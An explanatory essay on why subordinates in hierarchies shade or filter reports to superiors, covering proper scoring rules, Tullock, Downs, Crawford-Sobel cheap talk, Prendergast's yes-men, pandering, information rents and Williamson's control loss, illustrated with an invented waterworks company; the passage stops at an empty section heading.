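# Distorted reporting in hierarchies: how it misleads those at the top, and what corrects it

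## Why those at the top depend on reports from below

Distorted reporting in a hierarchy occurs when people lower down tell those above them something different from what they know, most often something rosier. Economists, political scientists and management scholars have written about it since at least the 1950s, with examples from companies, armies, ministries and whole states. Those at the top need reports because they cannot go and look for themselves, but the people who write them usually have something to gain or lose from how the top receives them.

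In his 1953 book *Organizational Revolution*, the economist Kenneth Boulding wrote that the president of even a small corporation could not take in everything its staff learn in a day, or give each of them orders. Hierarchy therefore works as "a sieve for information". People at each level turn some of what they hear into orders on the spot and pass upward only what they think the next level needs. Freedom Inc.'s *Kenneth Boulding and Bill Gore on hierarchy’s decease and cure* reprints the passage.

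### A company with five levels

An invented company that builds and runs waterworks illustrates the scale of this. It has five levels, the lowest made up of field offices that each look after one site. A district manager supervises five field offices, a regional manager five districts, a division head five regions, and the director five divisions, which makes 625 field offices. Each field office writes ten pages a month, and each manager condenses the fifty pages that come in to ten for the next level. The director therefore reads fifty pages a month, compared with the 6,250 that the field offices wrote, or 0.8 per cent as many, and no one who works at a site wrote any of the fifty.

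The field office is building a pumping station at one site. Its engineer has seen the ground move under the foundations and thinks the project has a 30% chance of failing. The director must soon decide whether to sign contracts for the pipeline that the station will feed.

A company could escape some of this by staying small. Bill Gore, an engineer who left du Pont and founded W. L. Gore, argued in a 1976 memo that cooperation drops steeply in groups of more than about 150, once people no longer all know one another. His company now has over 8,000 people, keeps its units to a few hundred and, according to Freedom Inc., an admiring account, has no hierarchy at all. Most large organisations have instead built hierarchies.

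In any pair of adjacent levels, the *subordinate* knows more and reports, and the *superior* receives the report and decides. Economists call them agent and principal. Managers in the middle are both. *Private information* is what the subordinate knows and the superior does not. The engineer's figure of three in ten is private until he puts it on paper. Once the district manager has read it, it becomes the district manager's private information, and he decides how much of it to show the regional manager.

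Communication researchers define distortion broadly. Fulk, Mani and McLaughlin describe it as the process of modifying messages on their way to a receiver, which includes even faithful summaries. The narrower term *upward distortion* covers only changes that make a report to a superior differ from what the reporter knows. An engineer might invent a finding, reporting that a survey found solid rock when nobody carried out a survey. He might also shade his report by writing "some settlement, within expectations" about movement that alarms him. Omission is harder to define, because a ten-page report leaves out nearly everything. It counts as distortion when a superior who took the report at face value would believe something the writer does not.

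Honest error differs from shading because the person reports what he believes, as when an engineer misreads his gauge and passes on the misreading. If nothing biases the gauges, such errors fall on both sides of the truth, and much of the error cancels out across 625 field offices. Shading by people who all fear the same reaction errs in the same direction, so it does not cancel out. The remedies also differ, since a better gauge does nothing for an engineer who already knows the reading and is afraid to send it. The two can look identical to the director, because when the station fails she knows only that the report was wrong.

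### When the honest report is also the best one

A rule is *incentive-compatible* when telling the truth is the reporter's best choice. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives a strict version for forecasts: a forecaster who believes that an event has probability p must expect a higher reward from reporting p than from reporting any other number. In statistics, a *scoring rule* rewards a forecaster according to his forecast and the later outcome, and it is *proper* if honest reporting is his best choice whatever he believes.

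Rules that look sensible can fail this test. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a rule that pays a forecaster the probability she assigned to whatever then happened. Under this rule, the engineer, who puts the chance of failure at 0.3, expects to receive 0.3q + 0.7(1 − q) = 0.7 − 0.4q if he reports q. He does best by reporting zero, so the rule the director meant as a reward for accuracy gives him a reason to call the station safe.

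The best-known proper rule is the quadratic one. Suppose the director charges the engineer the square of the gap between his report q and the outcome, where failure counts as 1 and success as 0. With probability p he pays (1 − q)², and with probability 1 − p he pays q². His expected charge is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

His report does not affect the second term on the right. The first term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so his expected charge is lowest when he reports what he believes.

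If the engineer's boss dislikes bad news, the engineer faces a career penalty, such as a slower promotion or a worse posting, on top of the penalty for inaccuracy. The career penalty is k times his report q, whatever later happens to the station. If he believes the probability is p, his total expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p) + kq. Its slope in q is 2(q − p) + k, which is zero at q = p − k/2, his best report. With k = 0.4, an engineer who believes the probability is 0.3 reports 0.1.

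| Reported risk of failure | Expected charge for inaccuracy | Career penalty (k = 0.4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 (his true belief) | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Even a very small k leads the engineer to shade his report slightly, because small departures from the honest report barely increase the deduction for inaccuracy. Moving from 0.3 to 0.29 increases that deduction by 0.0001 and, with k at 0.4, reduces his penalty by 0.004. An audit can have the same weakness if the auditor catches large departures from the truth more often than small ones, which is how *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* models auditing.

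The director also loses information that she cannot get back. If she knew that k was 0.4, she could add the missing 0.2 to a report of 0.1. But every engineer who believes the risk is 0.2 or less will report zero, so she cannot tell an engineer who sees no risk from one who sees a one-in-five chance of disaster. Once k reaches 0.6, the engineer at the pumping station reports zero too.

The director might try to compensate the engineer for the penalty. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) offers a remedy of this kind for a closely related case, in which an expert has a stake in the decision that his forecast will influence. Under ordinary scoring rules, such an expert will usually have a reason to misreport. Boutilier's "compensation rule" adds a payment to the expert's private stake so that the two together are equivalent to a normal scoring rule. For the engineer,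 the payment would be a bonus of 0.4q for bad news. But Boutilier's complete account of these rules assumes that the decision maker knows the expert's stake in full. When she is unsure of it, the paper gives only bounds on how far the expert will misreport and how much she will lose. A director would have to put a number on k, and much of k consists of things that nobody writes down, such as whom the division head invites to meetings.

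*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explains that a rule that is proper for someone who cares only about his average payment may not be proper for someone who dislikes gambling. One repair is to adjust the payments to the reporter's attitude to risk, but the payer must then know that attitude as well. If a gloomy report leads the director to cancel the station, she also can't score the engineer, because nobody will learn whether it would have failed.

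### Tullock, Downs and the SNAFU principle

The economic version of the idea goes back to Gordon Tullock, who spent nine years in the American foreign service and published *The Politics of Bureaucracy* in 1965. According to Stefanie Haeffele and Anne Hobson, writing for Econlib, scholars of public administration at the time held that a sense of duty motivated civil servants. Tullock assumed that they want promotion and prestige like anyone else. James Buchanan, his co-author on another book, later summed up the thesis by saying that the bureaucrat "responds to the rewards and punishments that he confronts" (quoted in Econlib's *Gordon Tullock*). Buchanan also complained that an irritating personal narrative of the foreign service years nearly buried the analysis. The evidence is limited because a good part of it comes from one man's career.

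Tullock argued that officials in a hierarchy cannot be assumed to have a reason to report the truth, since their standing depends on pleasing the person above them. Mises Wire, a libertarian outlet that is not neutral about government, illustrates the problem with a president's intelligence briefing. Officials at each level are supposed to pass on the best of what they receive, until the president reads two pages distilled from the work of hundreds of thousands of people and knows more about foreign affairs than anyone. Tullock's objection is that pleasing a superior may not mean telling him the truth. He treated simple garbling separately, calling it "whispering down the lane", and expected it to get worse with every person added to the chain.

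Anthony Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, turned similar assumptions into a list of predictions. He studied the "bureau", a large organisation whose full-time staff live mainly on their pay from it, are promoted according to someone's assessment of their work, and produce something that has no price on an outside market. Because they are promoted this way, they depend on their superiors rather than on any outside constituency. "Climbers" want power, income and prestige, "conservers" want to keep what they have, and others mix self-interest with loyalty to a policy, an organisation or the nation. Downs predicted that officials "inevitably distort" what they relay upwards, and that in a tall hierarchy those at the top may receive a very inaccurate picture, "overly optimistic" and coloured by their own preconceptions and policy desires.

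Optimism and preconception are separate errors that can distort reports in opposite directions. A director who has decided that her eastern division is badly run will hear about its failures, including some that did not happen, because she welcomes bad news about it. The word "inevitably" is too strong for the argument, since an engineer who faces the quadratic charge and no career penalty reports 0.3. Downs presented these claims as hypotheses. He left out the explanations when he condensed a manuscript of some 180,000 words into a 3,300-word paper, but his book *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) develops the theory at greater length.

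Many people who have never heard of Downs know the idea from satirical fiction. In *Illuminatus!*, a trilogy of novels by Robert Shea and Robert Anton Wilson, the character Hagbard Celine describes the SNAFU principle, named after a Second World War army acronym for "situation normal, all fucked up". In the passage, which a blogger reposted as *Illuminatus! Excerpt* (2012), Celine concludes that "communication is possible only between equals". He argues that people tell a man with a gun only what they think will not make him pull the trigger. Rulers, he says, try to see and decide for a whole society, but they hear only what is safe to tell them and become disoriented.

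Wilson later withdrew that last sentence in *Prometheus Rising*, calling it an over-simplification for satirical purposes. He offered a milder version, that communication flows freely between equals while dominance and submission warp it between people of unequal rank. The gun could stand for a dismissal notice or a court-martial. He gave the example of the FBI under J. Edgar Hoover, where, he wrote, an agent had to see communists everywhere or fall under suspicion himself. Wilson cited no records for this, but the example shows what Downs's second error would look like in practice, with subordinates sending up alarming reports because their chief expects them.

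Even the milder version puts too much weight on rank. A deckhand who finds a fire tells the captain at once and accurately, because the fire endangers them both. Two strangers haggling over a used car mislead each other freely, even though they are equals. The entry for *SNAFU principle* in a glossary of programmers' slang is better, because it keeps the line about equals but adds the reason that superiors reward pleasant lies more consistently than the truth. That reason concerns k, which can be high or low at any difference in rank.

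### Why dictatorships are the extreme case

Downs meant his theory to hold under any form of government that has bureaus, and his examples include the Soviet central planning agency, the Chinese Communist army, the US State Department and the University of California. States without free elections are still the most instructive cases, because officials there can be imprisoned or killed for reporting unwelcome news, and the ruler has few other sources to check their reports against. When he silences opposition parties and newspapers, he loses people who might have corrected the officials, and fear makes his subjects hide their discontent. The economist Ronald Wintrobe named this trap the dictator's dilemma.

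Boulding wrote that the larger and more authoritarian an organisation is, the likelier its top decision-makers are to be living in "purely imaginary worlds". The economist Oliver Williamson used that sentence as the abstract of a paper. Boulding asserted that there was a great deal of evidence for this, and he thought it was perhaps the most fundamental reason to expect that organisations eventually lose by growing. Dictatorships are useful to study because the effect is easier to see in them, but studying them doesn't show how strong it is in ordinary organisations.

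Firms have a corrective that ministries lack. Haeffele and Hobson, following Tullock, point to profit and loss, which show a company whether customers value what it makes and which of its methods work. They add in a footnote that the larger a firm grows, the more it may suffer from the troubles of any bureaucracy, although profit and loss eventually constrain it. The waterworks company's accounts may not show a loss until three years after the pumping station fails, and they will not show which of four people softened the warning. Boulding wrote that General Motors, Standard Oil and du Pont were large enough to have almost all the internal problems of a socialist state. Downs held that General Motors as a whole was not a bureau, but that Chevrolet's public relations department could be one, because nobody outside the firm buys what it produces.

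In a democracy, voters and newspapers give a minister information that her officials do not control. Voters can remove her but not the district manager, whose promotion still depends on the regional manager above him. She may learn from an election that people are angry about their water, but to find out which pumping station is sinking, she has to ask her chain of officials, as a dictator would.

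## Why a subordinate shades a report

A career penalty for bad news is enough to make the engineer at the pumping station shade his report, but he might shade it even without one. He might want a slightly bigger project than the director wants. The director might have only her own opinion to judge his report by. Even if they agree about which project is best, he may care more than she does that something gets built. Economists have modelled each of these cases with one reporter and one superior, so in what follows the engineer reports directly to the director.

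### Wanting slightly more than the superior wants

The director is deciding how much of a planned pipeline to build. The ground justifies building some share x of it, between 0 and 1. Only the engineer has seen the ground, and as far as the director knows, every value of x is equally likely. She wants to build exactly x, and her loss is the square of the difference between x and the share she builds. The engineer would like her to build x + b, perhaps because a longer pipeline means a larger field office, and his loss is the square of the difference between x + b and the share she builds. His report is *cheap talk*, meaning that sending it does not itself affect his loss and she cannot verify it. This is the standard example of a model that Crawford and Sobel (1982) introduced in *Strategic Information Transmission*.

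Suppose b is 0.05 and an engineer knows that x is 0.40. If the director believed exact figures, the engineer would write 0.45 and get the pipeline he wanted. She might anticipate this and subtract 0.05 from whatever he writes, but then he would write 0.50. He would offset any other fixed correction in the same way, so she cannot rely on an exact figure, however small b is.

The director can believe a range, because an engineer who reports only ranges can't exaggerate slightly. Suppose the engineer says only that the ground is poor, fair or good, and the director then builds the average share for that range.

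| Report | True share x | Width of range | Share the director builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 to 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Fair | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Good | 0.47 to 1 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

An engineer who knows that x is 0.40 wants her to build 0.45. If he says "fair", she builds 0.30, which is 0.15 too little for him. If he says "good", she builds 0.73, which is 0.28 too much. So he says "fair", which is true.

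The borders have to fall where an engineer has no preference between the two neighbouring words. At x = 0.467 he wants 0.517, which is exactly halfway between 0.300 and 0.733. In notes for a course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, derives the general condition. If a(n) is the nth border, then

a(n+1) = 2a(n) − a(n−1) + 4b,

which means that each range is wider than the one below it by 4b. With b at 0.05 the widths grow by 0.2 each time, so three ranges have widths w, w + 0.2 and w + 0.4. These add up to 1 when w is 0.133. A fourth range does not fit, because even if the lowest had no width at all the other three would need 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2. In general, N ranges need more than 4b(1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)) = 2N(N − 1)b, so the largest possible N is the largest for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. If b is 0.25 or more, only one range fits and the report tells the director nothing. Ten ranges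 would require b to be below 0.0056, a disagreement of about half a per cent of the scale.

"Good" is the least informative report because it covers the widest range, more than half of the possible values of x. "Poor" places x within a range 0.13 wide, because an engineer who wants more pipeline has little to gain from describing the ground as worse than it is. A director who knows which way her engineers lean should therefore treat a bad report as fairly precise and a good one as vague.

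She can be badly off even when every word is true. At x = 0.48 the engineer says "good" and she builds 0.73, but she would have come closer if he had said "fair". Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey also called *Strategic Information Transmission*, call such cases intentional vagueness, where the sender's message differs from the one the receiver would have preferred.

The engineer loses from this too. The director's average squared error is 0.016, compared with 0.083 if she heard nothing. His average loss is 0.018, but it would be 0.0025 if she always knew x exactly. Before he looks at the ground, he would gladly commit to reporting exactly what he finds. But after he has looked, he has a reason to add a little to the figure, and the director knows that he does.

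The model does not guarantee that the two of them reach even three ranges. Two ranges are also possible, as is "babbling", in which she ignores his reports and he therefore has no reason to put any information in them. According to Wolitzky, Crawford and Sobel argued informally that people would settle on the most informative arrangement, but it is safer to treat three as the maximum. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that such arrangements exist, but they repaired the proof and confirmed the theorem.

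The account so far leaves out conscience, since the engineer cares only about what the director builds. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most theoretical work on direct communication into models where people can lie freely and models where they can withhold information but not lie. Real reports fall somewhere between the two. Blume and colleagues describe a variant by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani in which a lie hurts the sender more the further it is from the truth. If the scale has no upper limit, the sender's reports are inflated but still convey exact information.

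If the engineer's discomfort at misreporting equals c times the square of the gap between his report and the truth, he overstates by b/c, the point at which exaggerating further would add as much discomfort as benefit. With b at 0.05 and c at 0.5, every engineer overstates by 0.10. A director who understands this subtracts 0.10 and recovers the truth. A director who takes the reports literally builds too much every time. On a scale that stops at 1, engineers with very good ground cannot inflate their reports by the full amount, so those reports bunch together at the top.

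The models also assume that people calculate well. In *Strategic Communication Under Perceived Misalignment of Interests*, Ballyk (2025) tested senders who knew that their interests matched the receiver's, while the receiver was wary of them. Most senders communicated badly, and many did so in a way that would have been best only if the receiver had not been wary. They had failed to think through how the receiver would respond to each message, and they did better when Ballyk prompted them to. Neither a reluctance to lie nor wrong beliefs explained most of the bad communication. A director who has learned to discount her engineers' reports may therefore misread an unbiased engineer, partly because he doesn't allow for her suspicion.

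### Guessing what the superior thinks

Scoring rules are no use when nobody will ever learn the right answer, for instance whether a reorganisation five years ago was a good idea. The director can then judge the engineer's report only against her own opinion. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows how this gives a worker a reason to conform to his supervisor's opinion, even though the supervisor wants his honest view.

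*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the model. A boss has a rough estimate of some number and wants an employee to work at finding a better one. She cannot see how hard he works, so she pays him more the closer his estimate comes to hers. This makes some sense, since two people trying to measure the same thing will tend to agree, but it causes trouble when the employee can also find out what the boss thinks.

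The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Prendergast's paper. The engineer and the director each have an estimate of what the station will cost, and both started with no idea of the figure. The errors in the engineer's survey and the director's opinion each have variance 1, in millions squared. The engineer got some idea of her opinion from a remark in a meeting, and his reading of it adds a third error with variance 1. All three errors are independent.

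As an estimate of the true cost, the engineer's glimpse of the director's opinion has a variance of 2, because it contains both her error and his misreading of her. His survey has a variance of 1. The best estimate weights each source by the inverse of its variance, which gives the survey 2/3 and the glimpse 1/3. As an estimate of her opinion, the glimpse has a variance of 1, while the survey has a variance of 2, because its own error is added to hers. To come as close as possible to her opinion, he therefore has to give the glimpse 2/3 and the survey 1/3. If his survey gives 30 million and the glimpse suggests 27 million, his best estimate of the cost is 29 million, but the report that pays him best is 28 million.

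Even a wholly honest engineer would move some way towards the director's opinion, because it is real evidence about the cost. She therefore can't object to deference as such, which makes the shading hard to spot. But shading leaves her with a much less accurate estimate than an honest report would. Her opinion alone has an error variance of 1. Combining it as well as possible with his honest best estimate reduces the variance to 0.56, while combining it with the report that benefits him most reduces it only to 0.83. She can't undo the shading by arithmetic because she doesn't know exactly what he glimpsed. If she had announced her opinion beforehand, he would repeat it, and she would learn nothing from his report.

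By this logic a boss should keep her views to herself until the reports are in. Overcoming Bias objects that most bosses who have yes-men make their opinions clear instead. The post suggests, without data, that they may be displaying dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their staff agree with them. The objection is still fair, because Prendergast's model explains why a well-meaning superior gets conformity she does not want, whereas many superiors seem to want it.

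The director could stop rewarding agreement and pay a flat salary. The engineer would then have no reason to shade the figure, or to spend a week taking careful measurements. Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to forgo incentive pay to keep its workers honest, even though it loses some of their effort. He also found that the urge to conform is likely to lead to more centralised decisions.

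Favouritism can be a second reason for weak incentives. *Favoritism in Organizations* (Prendergast and Topel, 1993) models supervisors who use subjective evaluations to help the people they like. In the model, firms respond by making pay depend less on measured performance and by allocating rewards through bureaucratic procedures, even though the procedures are inefficient. Monitoring the supervisors' decisions directly would create yes-men, among other problems. A rigid pay scale may therefore be a reasonable defence against both favouritism and flattery.

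Prendergast's assumption that nobody will ever learn the truth also leaves out embarrassment. If the station gets built and costs 33 million, people may remember who said 28. An engineer who expects to work with the same director for twenty years has a reason to protect his record, which should bring his report closer to the survey. But if the director thinks that competent engineers usually come up with about 27 million, an engineer who wants to look competent has another reason to shade his figure downwards.

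### Agreeing on almost everything

A subordinate may shade a report even when he and his superior rank the projects identically. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an adviser who shares the decision-maker's view of every project but gets nothing if she chooses none of them. Its example has two projects, which could be a tunnel and a surface pipe on which an engineer advises a director. The tunnel is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the pipe is worth 4 or 6. The two values are independent, and only the engineer knows them. He and the director both gain the full value of whatever she builds. If she builds neither, she can spend the money elsewhere and gain, say, 5.2, while he gains nothing.

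Suppose he always recommends the better project. He recommends the tunnel only when it is worth 7, so she accepts. He recommends the pipe only when the tunnel is worth 1. The pipe is then worth 4 or 6, an average of 5, which is less than 5.2, so she refuses. But if he knows she will refuse the pipe, he does better to recommend a tunnel worth 1 than to get nothing, so he will not always recommend the better project.

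A less honest arrangement is stable. When the tunnel is worth 1 and the pipe 4, the engineer recommends the tunnel one time in three. With any other pair of values, he recommends the better project. Because he sometimes holds back a mediocre pipe, the pipes he does recommend are worth 5.2 on average, and the director accepts one in four of them. She accepts every tunnel, because the tunnels he recommends are still worth 6.1 on average. So when the tunnel is worth 1 and the pipe 4, the engineer does equally well recommending either, since a one-in-four chance of 4 is worth the same to him as a certain 1.

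Che and colleagues call this *pandering*. As a result, the company sometimes builds a tunnel worth 1 when the engineer and the director would both have preferred a pipe worth 4. The director understands this and follows the recommendation anyway. The tunnel is also the worse project on average, worth 4 to the pipe's 5. The engineer favours it because an honest recommendation of a tunnel would be very good news, and one of a pipe would be only fairly good news.

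In the example, a better alternative use for the money can leave the director worse off. While the alternative is worth 5 or less, she can expect 6, because the engineer recommends honestly and she always accepts. When it is worth 5.2 she can expect 5.75, and when it is worth 5.5 she can expect only 5.5. Above that, the engineer can't persuade her to build anything, even when the tunnel is worth 7. A superior who makes it known that she is ready to cancel everything may therefore get worse advice.

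Some experimental evidence supports this. Chung and Harbaugh found that laboratory subjects playing the expert pandered to decision makers, who partly discounted the advice. Most subjects were somewhat averse to lying, which weakened the effect but did not remove it. Making the expert's incentives transparent could improve communication but did not ensure unbiased advice.

An engineer can pander without being ambitious. Che and colleagues point out that the adviser in their model is not trying to look able or loyal and is not thinking about any later decision. The model therefore leaves out the effects of reputation and repeated dealings. In a company that builds a tunnel every year, the director would find out what each one was worth, and an engineer who had talked her into two bad tunnels would have trouble persuading her to build a third.

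### Why superiors do not simply pay for the truth

If shading is a response to incentives, the director might look for incentives that make it pointless. The *revelation principle*, a theorem that several economists including Roger Myerson proved in the 1970s, seems at first to imply that she can find them. If a superior can reach a result under some set of rules, however much the subordinate lies, she can also reach it under rules that make honest reporting the subordinate's best choice.

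The proof works by changing the consequences of each report. The engineer with the career penalty believes that the risk of failure is 0.3 but reports 0.1. The director could promise that anyone who writes 0.3 will get exactly the pay, the career and the decision about the pipeline that a report of 0.1 used to bring. Writing 0.3 would then be his best choice, because it would get him the outcome he used to get by shading. The director would read an honest report, but she would have promised to act as if she had read the old one. So the theorem doesn't establish whether honesty will improve her decisions. Economists use it because it lets them look for the best possible rules while considering only those under which people report honestly.

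It also assumes that the director will keep her promise. Crawford and Sobel's model excludes such promises, which is why exact reports fail there. If she could commit to building 0.05 more than the engineer reports, he would report x exactly. Her squared error would always be 0.0025, less than a sixth of the average with three ranges. But once she has read 0.40, she will want to build 0.40, and he knows that. Letting him decide the length of the pipeline gives the same result and is easier to stick to, because she never sees the figure that would tempt her to change it. For a small b, the director is better off giving up the decision than keeping it and asking for advice.

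In the example of the tunnel and the pipe, she can expect 6 if she hands over the choice and 5.75 if she listens to advice. She can raise this to about 6.08 by promising to accept every tunnel and one pipe in four. These are the same proportions as before, but because the promise binds her, the engineer no longer needs to lie to keep her willing. To keep the promise, she has to accept some pipes that are worth 5 on average when she could have had 5.2. For projects whose values vary continuously, Che and colleagues found that even the best promise usually leaves some pandering.

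A cleverer contract might also remove the choice between effort and honesty in Prendergast's model. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) argue in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that "integrity contracts" can secure both. The cost illustration shows how something similar could work. The director asks the engineer for two figures, his survey result and his glimpse of her opinion. She applies the weights of 1/3 and 2/3 herself and pays him according to how close the result comes to her opinion. Writing the true figures, 30 and 27, then pays him as well as any other answer, and she learns what the survey found. But writing 28 twice pays him exactly as well, so she depends on him to choose the truth when he gains nothing by it. She must also state her own opinion honestly afterwards, even though changing it slightly might save her money. And few employees would be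 comfortable telling the director in writing what they think she wants to hear.

Even a superior who always keeps her word has to pay for honest reports. Suppose that a station costs a field office either 10 or 14 million to build, with equal probability, and only the office knows which. If the director refunds whatever cost the office reports, it will always report 14. To get an honest report when the cost is 10, she must let the office keep at least the 4 million it could have made by lying. Economists call this extra payment an *information rent*. If she wants the station built in either case, she pays 14 million every time.

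She may decide that the truth is not worth paying that much for. If the station is worth 16 million to her, paying 14 million leaves her with 2 million. If she offers 10 million and half the offices turn her down, she gains 6 million half the time, or 3 million on average. So she prefers to go without the expensive stations, even though each is worth more than it costs. Private information causes this loss without anyone filing a false report.

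Dixit (2006), in *Predatory States and Failing States*, applied this reasoning to governments, where officials know better than the ruler what a public service costs. A predatory ruler wants as much money as possible for himself, so he accepts a larger cut in public services in order to pay officials less for telling the truth. A fully benevolent ruler makes no such cut if he can transfer money without waste. The paper is theoretical, and Dixit warns that the results depend heavily on what the ruler can observe.

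Unlike most of these models, Dixit's includes officials' concern for the citizens they serve. When a ruler can see the fees officials collect but not the services they provide, a generous ruler does better the more his officials care, while a predatory ruler does better with officials who care little or not at all.

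## What happens to a report as it passes through several levels

Each manager in the waterworks company condenses fifty pages to ten, so most of what the engineer wrote would not reach the director even if nobody had anything to hide.

An honest summary leaves out whatever matters least to the reader's decisions. If the moving ground is the most serious problem in the district, an honest district manager reports it and leaves out the late paint deliveries, and an honest regional manager does the same. A warning can therefore survive several rounds of summarising that together discard more than 99% of the pages. A biased manager also sends up ten pages, but he chooses them by how they will affect him. To tell him from an honest manager, the director would have to read the pages each left out, because the biased manager discards serious news, most of it bad, rather than minor news of every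 kind.

Honest people also distort what they pass on. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) describes experiments in which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass stories and arguments along a chain by word of mouth. Names and numbers rarely lasted more than a few retellings, and some opinions turned into their opposites, yet participants often believed they had left out only unimportant details. When eighteen people each redrew the previous person's picture, an owl became a cat. Written reports should be distorted less, since a manager can copy a figure exactly or attach the original page.

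### The arithmetic of repeated filtering

Suppose the engineer's warning has to get past five people at successive levels: the head of his field office, the district manager, the regional manager, the division head and the head of the director's own office. If each of them passes on bad news with probability 0.8, the warning reaches the director with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. She never hears about two-thirds of the bad news, even though each person passes on most of it.

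| Chance that each level passes the news on | After 1 level | After 3 levels | After 5 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

For the warning to have a 90% chance of arriving, each of the five would have to pass on 98% of bad news.

The director also learns less from hearing nothing when reports pass through more people. Suppose that 30% of stations stand on moving ground and nobody raises false alarms. If there is one person between her and the engineer, a station she hears nothing about has an 8% chance of standing on moving ground. If there are five, the chance is 22%, not far below the 30% she would assume without any reporting system.

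This calculation assumes that the five people decide independently. In practice, they react to the same features of a warning. If half of all warnings are so alarming that everyone passes them on, and each person passes on any other warning with probability 0.6, then each still passes on 80% overall. But 54% of warnings now reach the top, and all the missing ones are less alarming. Dependence can also reduce the number that reach the top, because a manager who expects his superior to bury a warning has little reason to send it.

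The calculation also assumes that a report has only one route to the director. A second, independent route with the same chance of success would raise the probability from 0.33 to 0.55. If ten sites had the same faulty pump and their warnings travelled separately, at least one would get through 98% of the time. In practice, warnings from one region pass through the same regional manager, so the true figure would be lower, but a fault common to many sites still has a far better chance of reaching the director than a fault at only one.

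Finally, the calculation assumes that news arrives whole or not at all. If people shade their reports instead, a warning can disappear faster. The engineer who faced a career penalty of 0.4 times his reported risk believed the risk was 0.3 but reported 0.1. If the district manager takes the 0.1 at face value and faces the same penalty, his best report is zero.

### Williamson and the size of firms

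Oliver Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) uses this kind of loss to explain why firms do not grow for ever. One manager can supervise only so many people, so a growing firm has to add levels. Each new level puts the top executive one step further from the facts. He was already fully occupied, so he can learn about the new parts of the firm only by giving up detail about the old ones. His instructions also become less detailed and pass through one more level. Williamson called the combined damage *control loss*. Conflicting aims make it worse, but Williamson held that it occurs even when subordinates want exactly what their superiors want.

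In his model, each manager supervises s people, and each subordinate carries out a fraction a of a superior's intentions. A firm with n levels has sⁿ⁻¹ workers at the bottom, but their useful output is only (a × s)ⁿ⁻¹ because the firm loses some control at each of the n − 1 steps. Adding a level multiplies the wage bill by about s but multiplies output by only a × s.

To illustrate how this produces a limit, suppose s is 5 and a is 0.9. A field worker earns 1, and people at each higher level earn 50% more than those one level below. A field worker whose work fully served the director's intentions would produce 2.4 after other costs.

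| Levels | Field workers | Value of output | Wages | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 49 | 35 | 14 |
| 4 | 125 | 219 | 177 | 42 |
| 5 | 625 | 984 | 891 | 93 |
| 6 | 3,125 | 4,429 | 4,461 | −32 |

The best number of levels is five if each level loses 10%, but ten if each loses 5%, in which case the firm employs nearly two million field workers. The model gives a reason for a limit but little idea of where it lies, unless someone can measure the loss per level to within a few percentage points.

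Other economists questioned whether such a limit follows. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that errors add up along the chain rather than compounding, and that good monitoring can reduce them, so firms could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because no copy can be more faithful than its original. That is true when a manager has only the copy, but a manager who checks the source himself can restore what was lost. Calvo and Wellisz (1978) found that the limit depends on how supervision works. If employees cannot tell when someone is monitoring them, the height of the hierarchy does not limit the firm's size. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn object that this result needs implausible extra assumptions, and cite a later mathematical refutation.

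Their extension of Williamson's model lets the quality of communication vary over time. In their simulation, every organisation eventually reaches a point where its head lacks the information to diagnose what is going wrong and can no longer correct it. They found the same for organisations without a hierarchy, so the result is a weak argument against hierarchies in particular. It also comes from a simulated equation rather than the records of real firms.

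### Why the director cannot simply discount good news

A director who knows that her subordinates exaggerate might mark down every favorable report. This works if the exaggeration is known and uniform. If each of five levels adds exactly 5 percentage points to a station's reported progress, she can subtract 25 points to get the true figure.

If she knows only how often people exaggerate, her estimates are less accurate. Suppose each of five levels independently adds 5 points half the time. She subtracts the average exaggeration of 12.5 points and is right on average, but her estimate for any one station is typically off by about 5.6 points, and sometimes by 12.5.

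Discounting reports can't separate good cases from bad ones when both produce the same report. Of a hundred stations, thirty stand on moving ground, but only about ten warnings reach the person at the top. The other ninety reports all read "no concerns", and about twenty of them come from stations in trouble. She can correctly put the average risk for these ninety stations at 22%, but that figure is too high for seventy of them and far too low for the other twenty. If she strengthens all ninety foundations, she wastes most of the money on stations that don't need it.

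A discount also penalises people who report honestly. Suppose most sites overstate their progress by 10 points and the director subtracts 10 from every figure. If an engineer truthfully reports that his station is 60% complete, she will conclude that it is only half finished. Next month he will add 10 points, even though he has no wish to exaggerate, because that is now the only way to give her the true figure.

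A director may also correct too much for exaggeration. In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) had a player who knew the true state advise another, who had to match it. The adviser had an incentive to exaggerate. With both three and five possible states, the advisers' messages revealed more of the truth than the theory predicts. The director would have misread these advisers if she had assumed that they exaggerated as much as was in their interest. But nobody's career was at stake in the laboratory, so her own engineers may be less forthcoming.

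### When every manager has aims of his own

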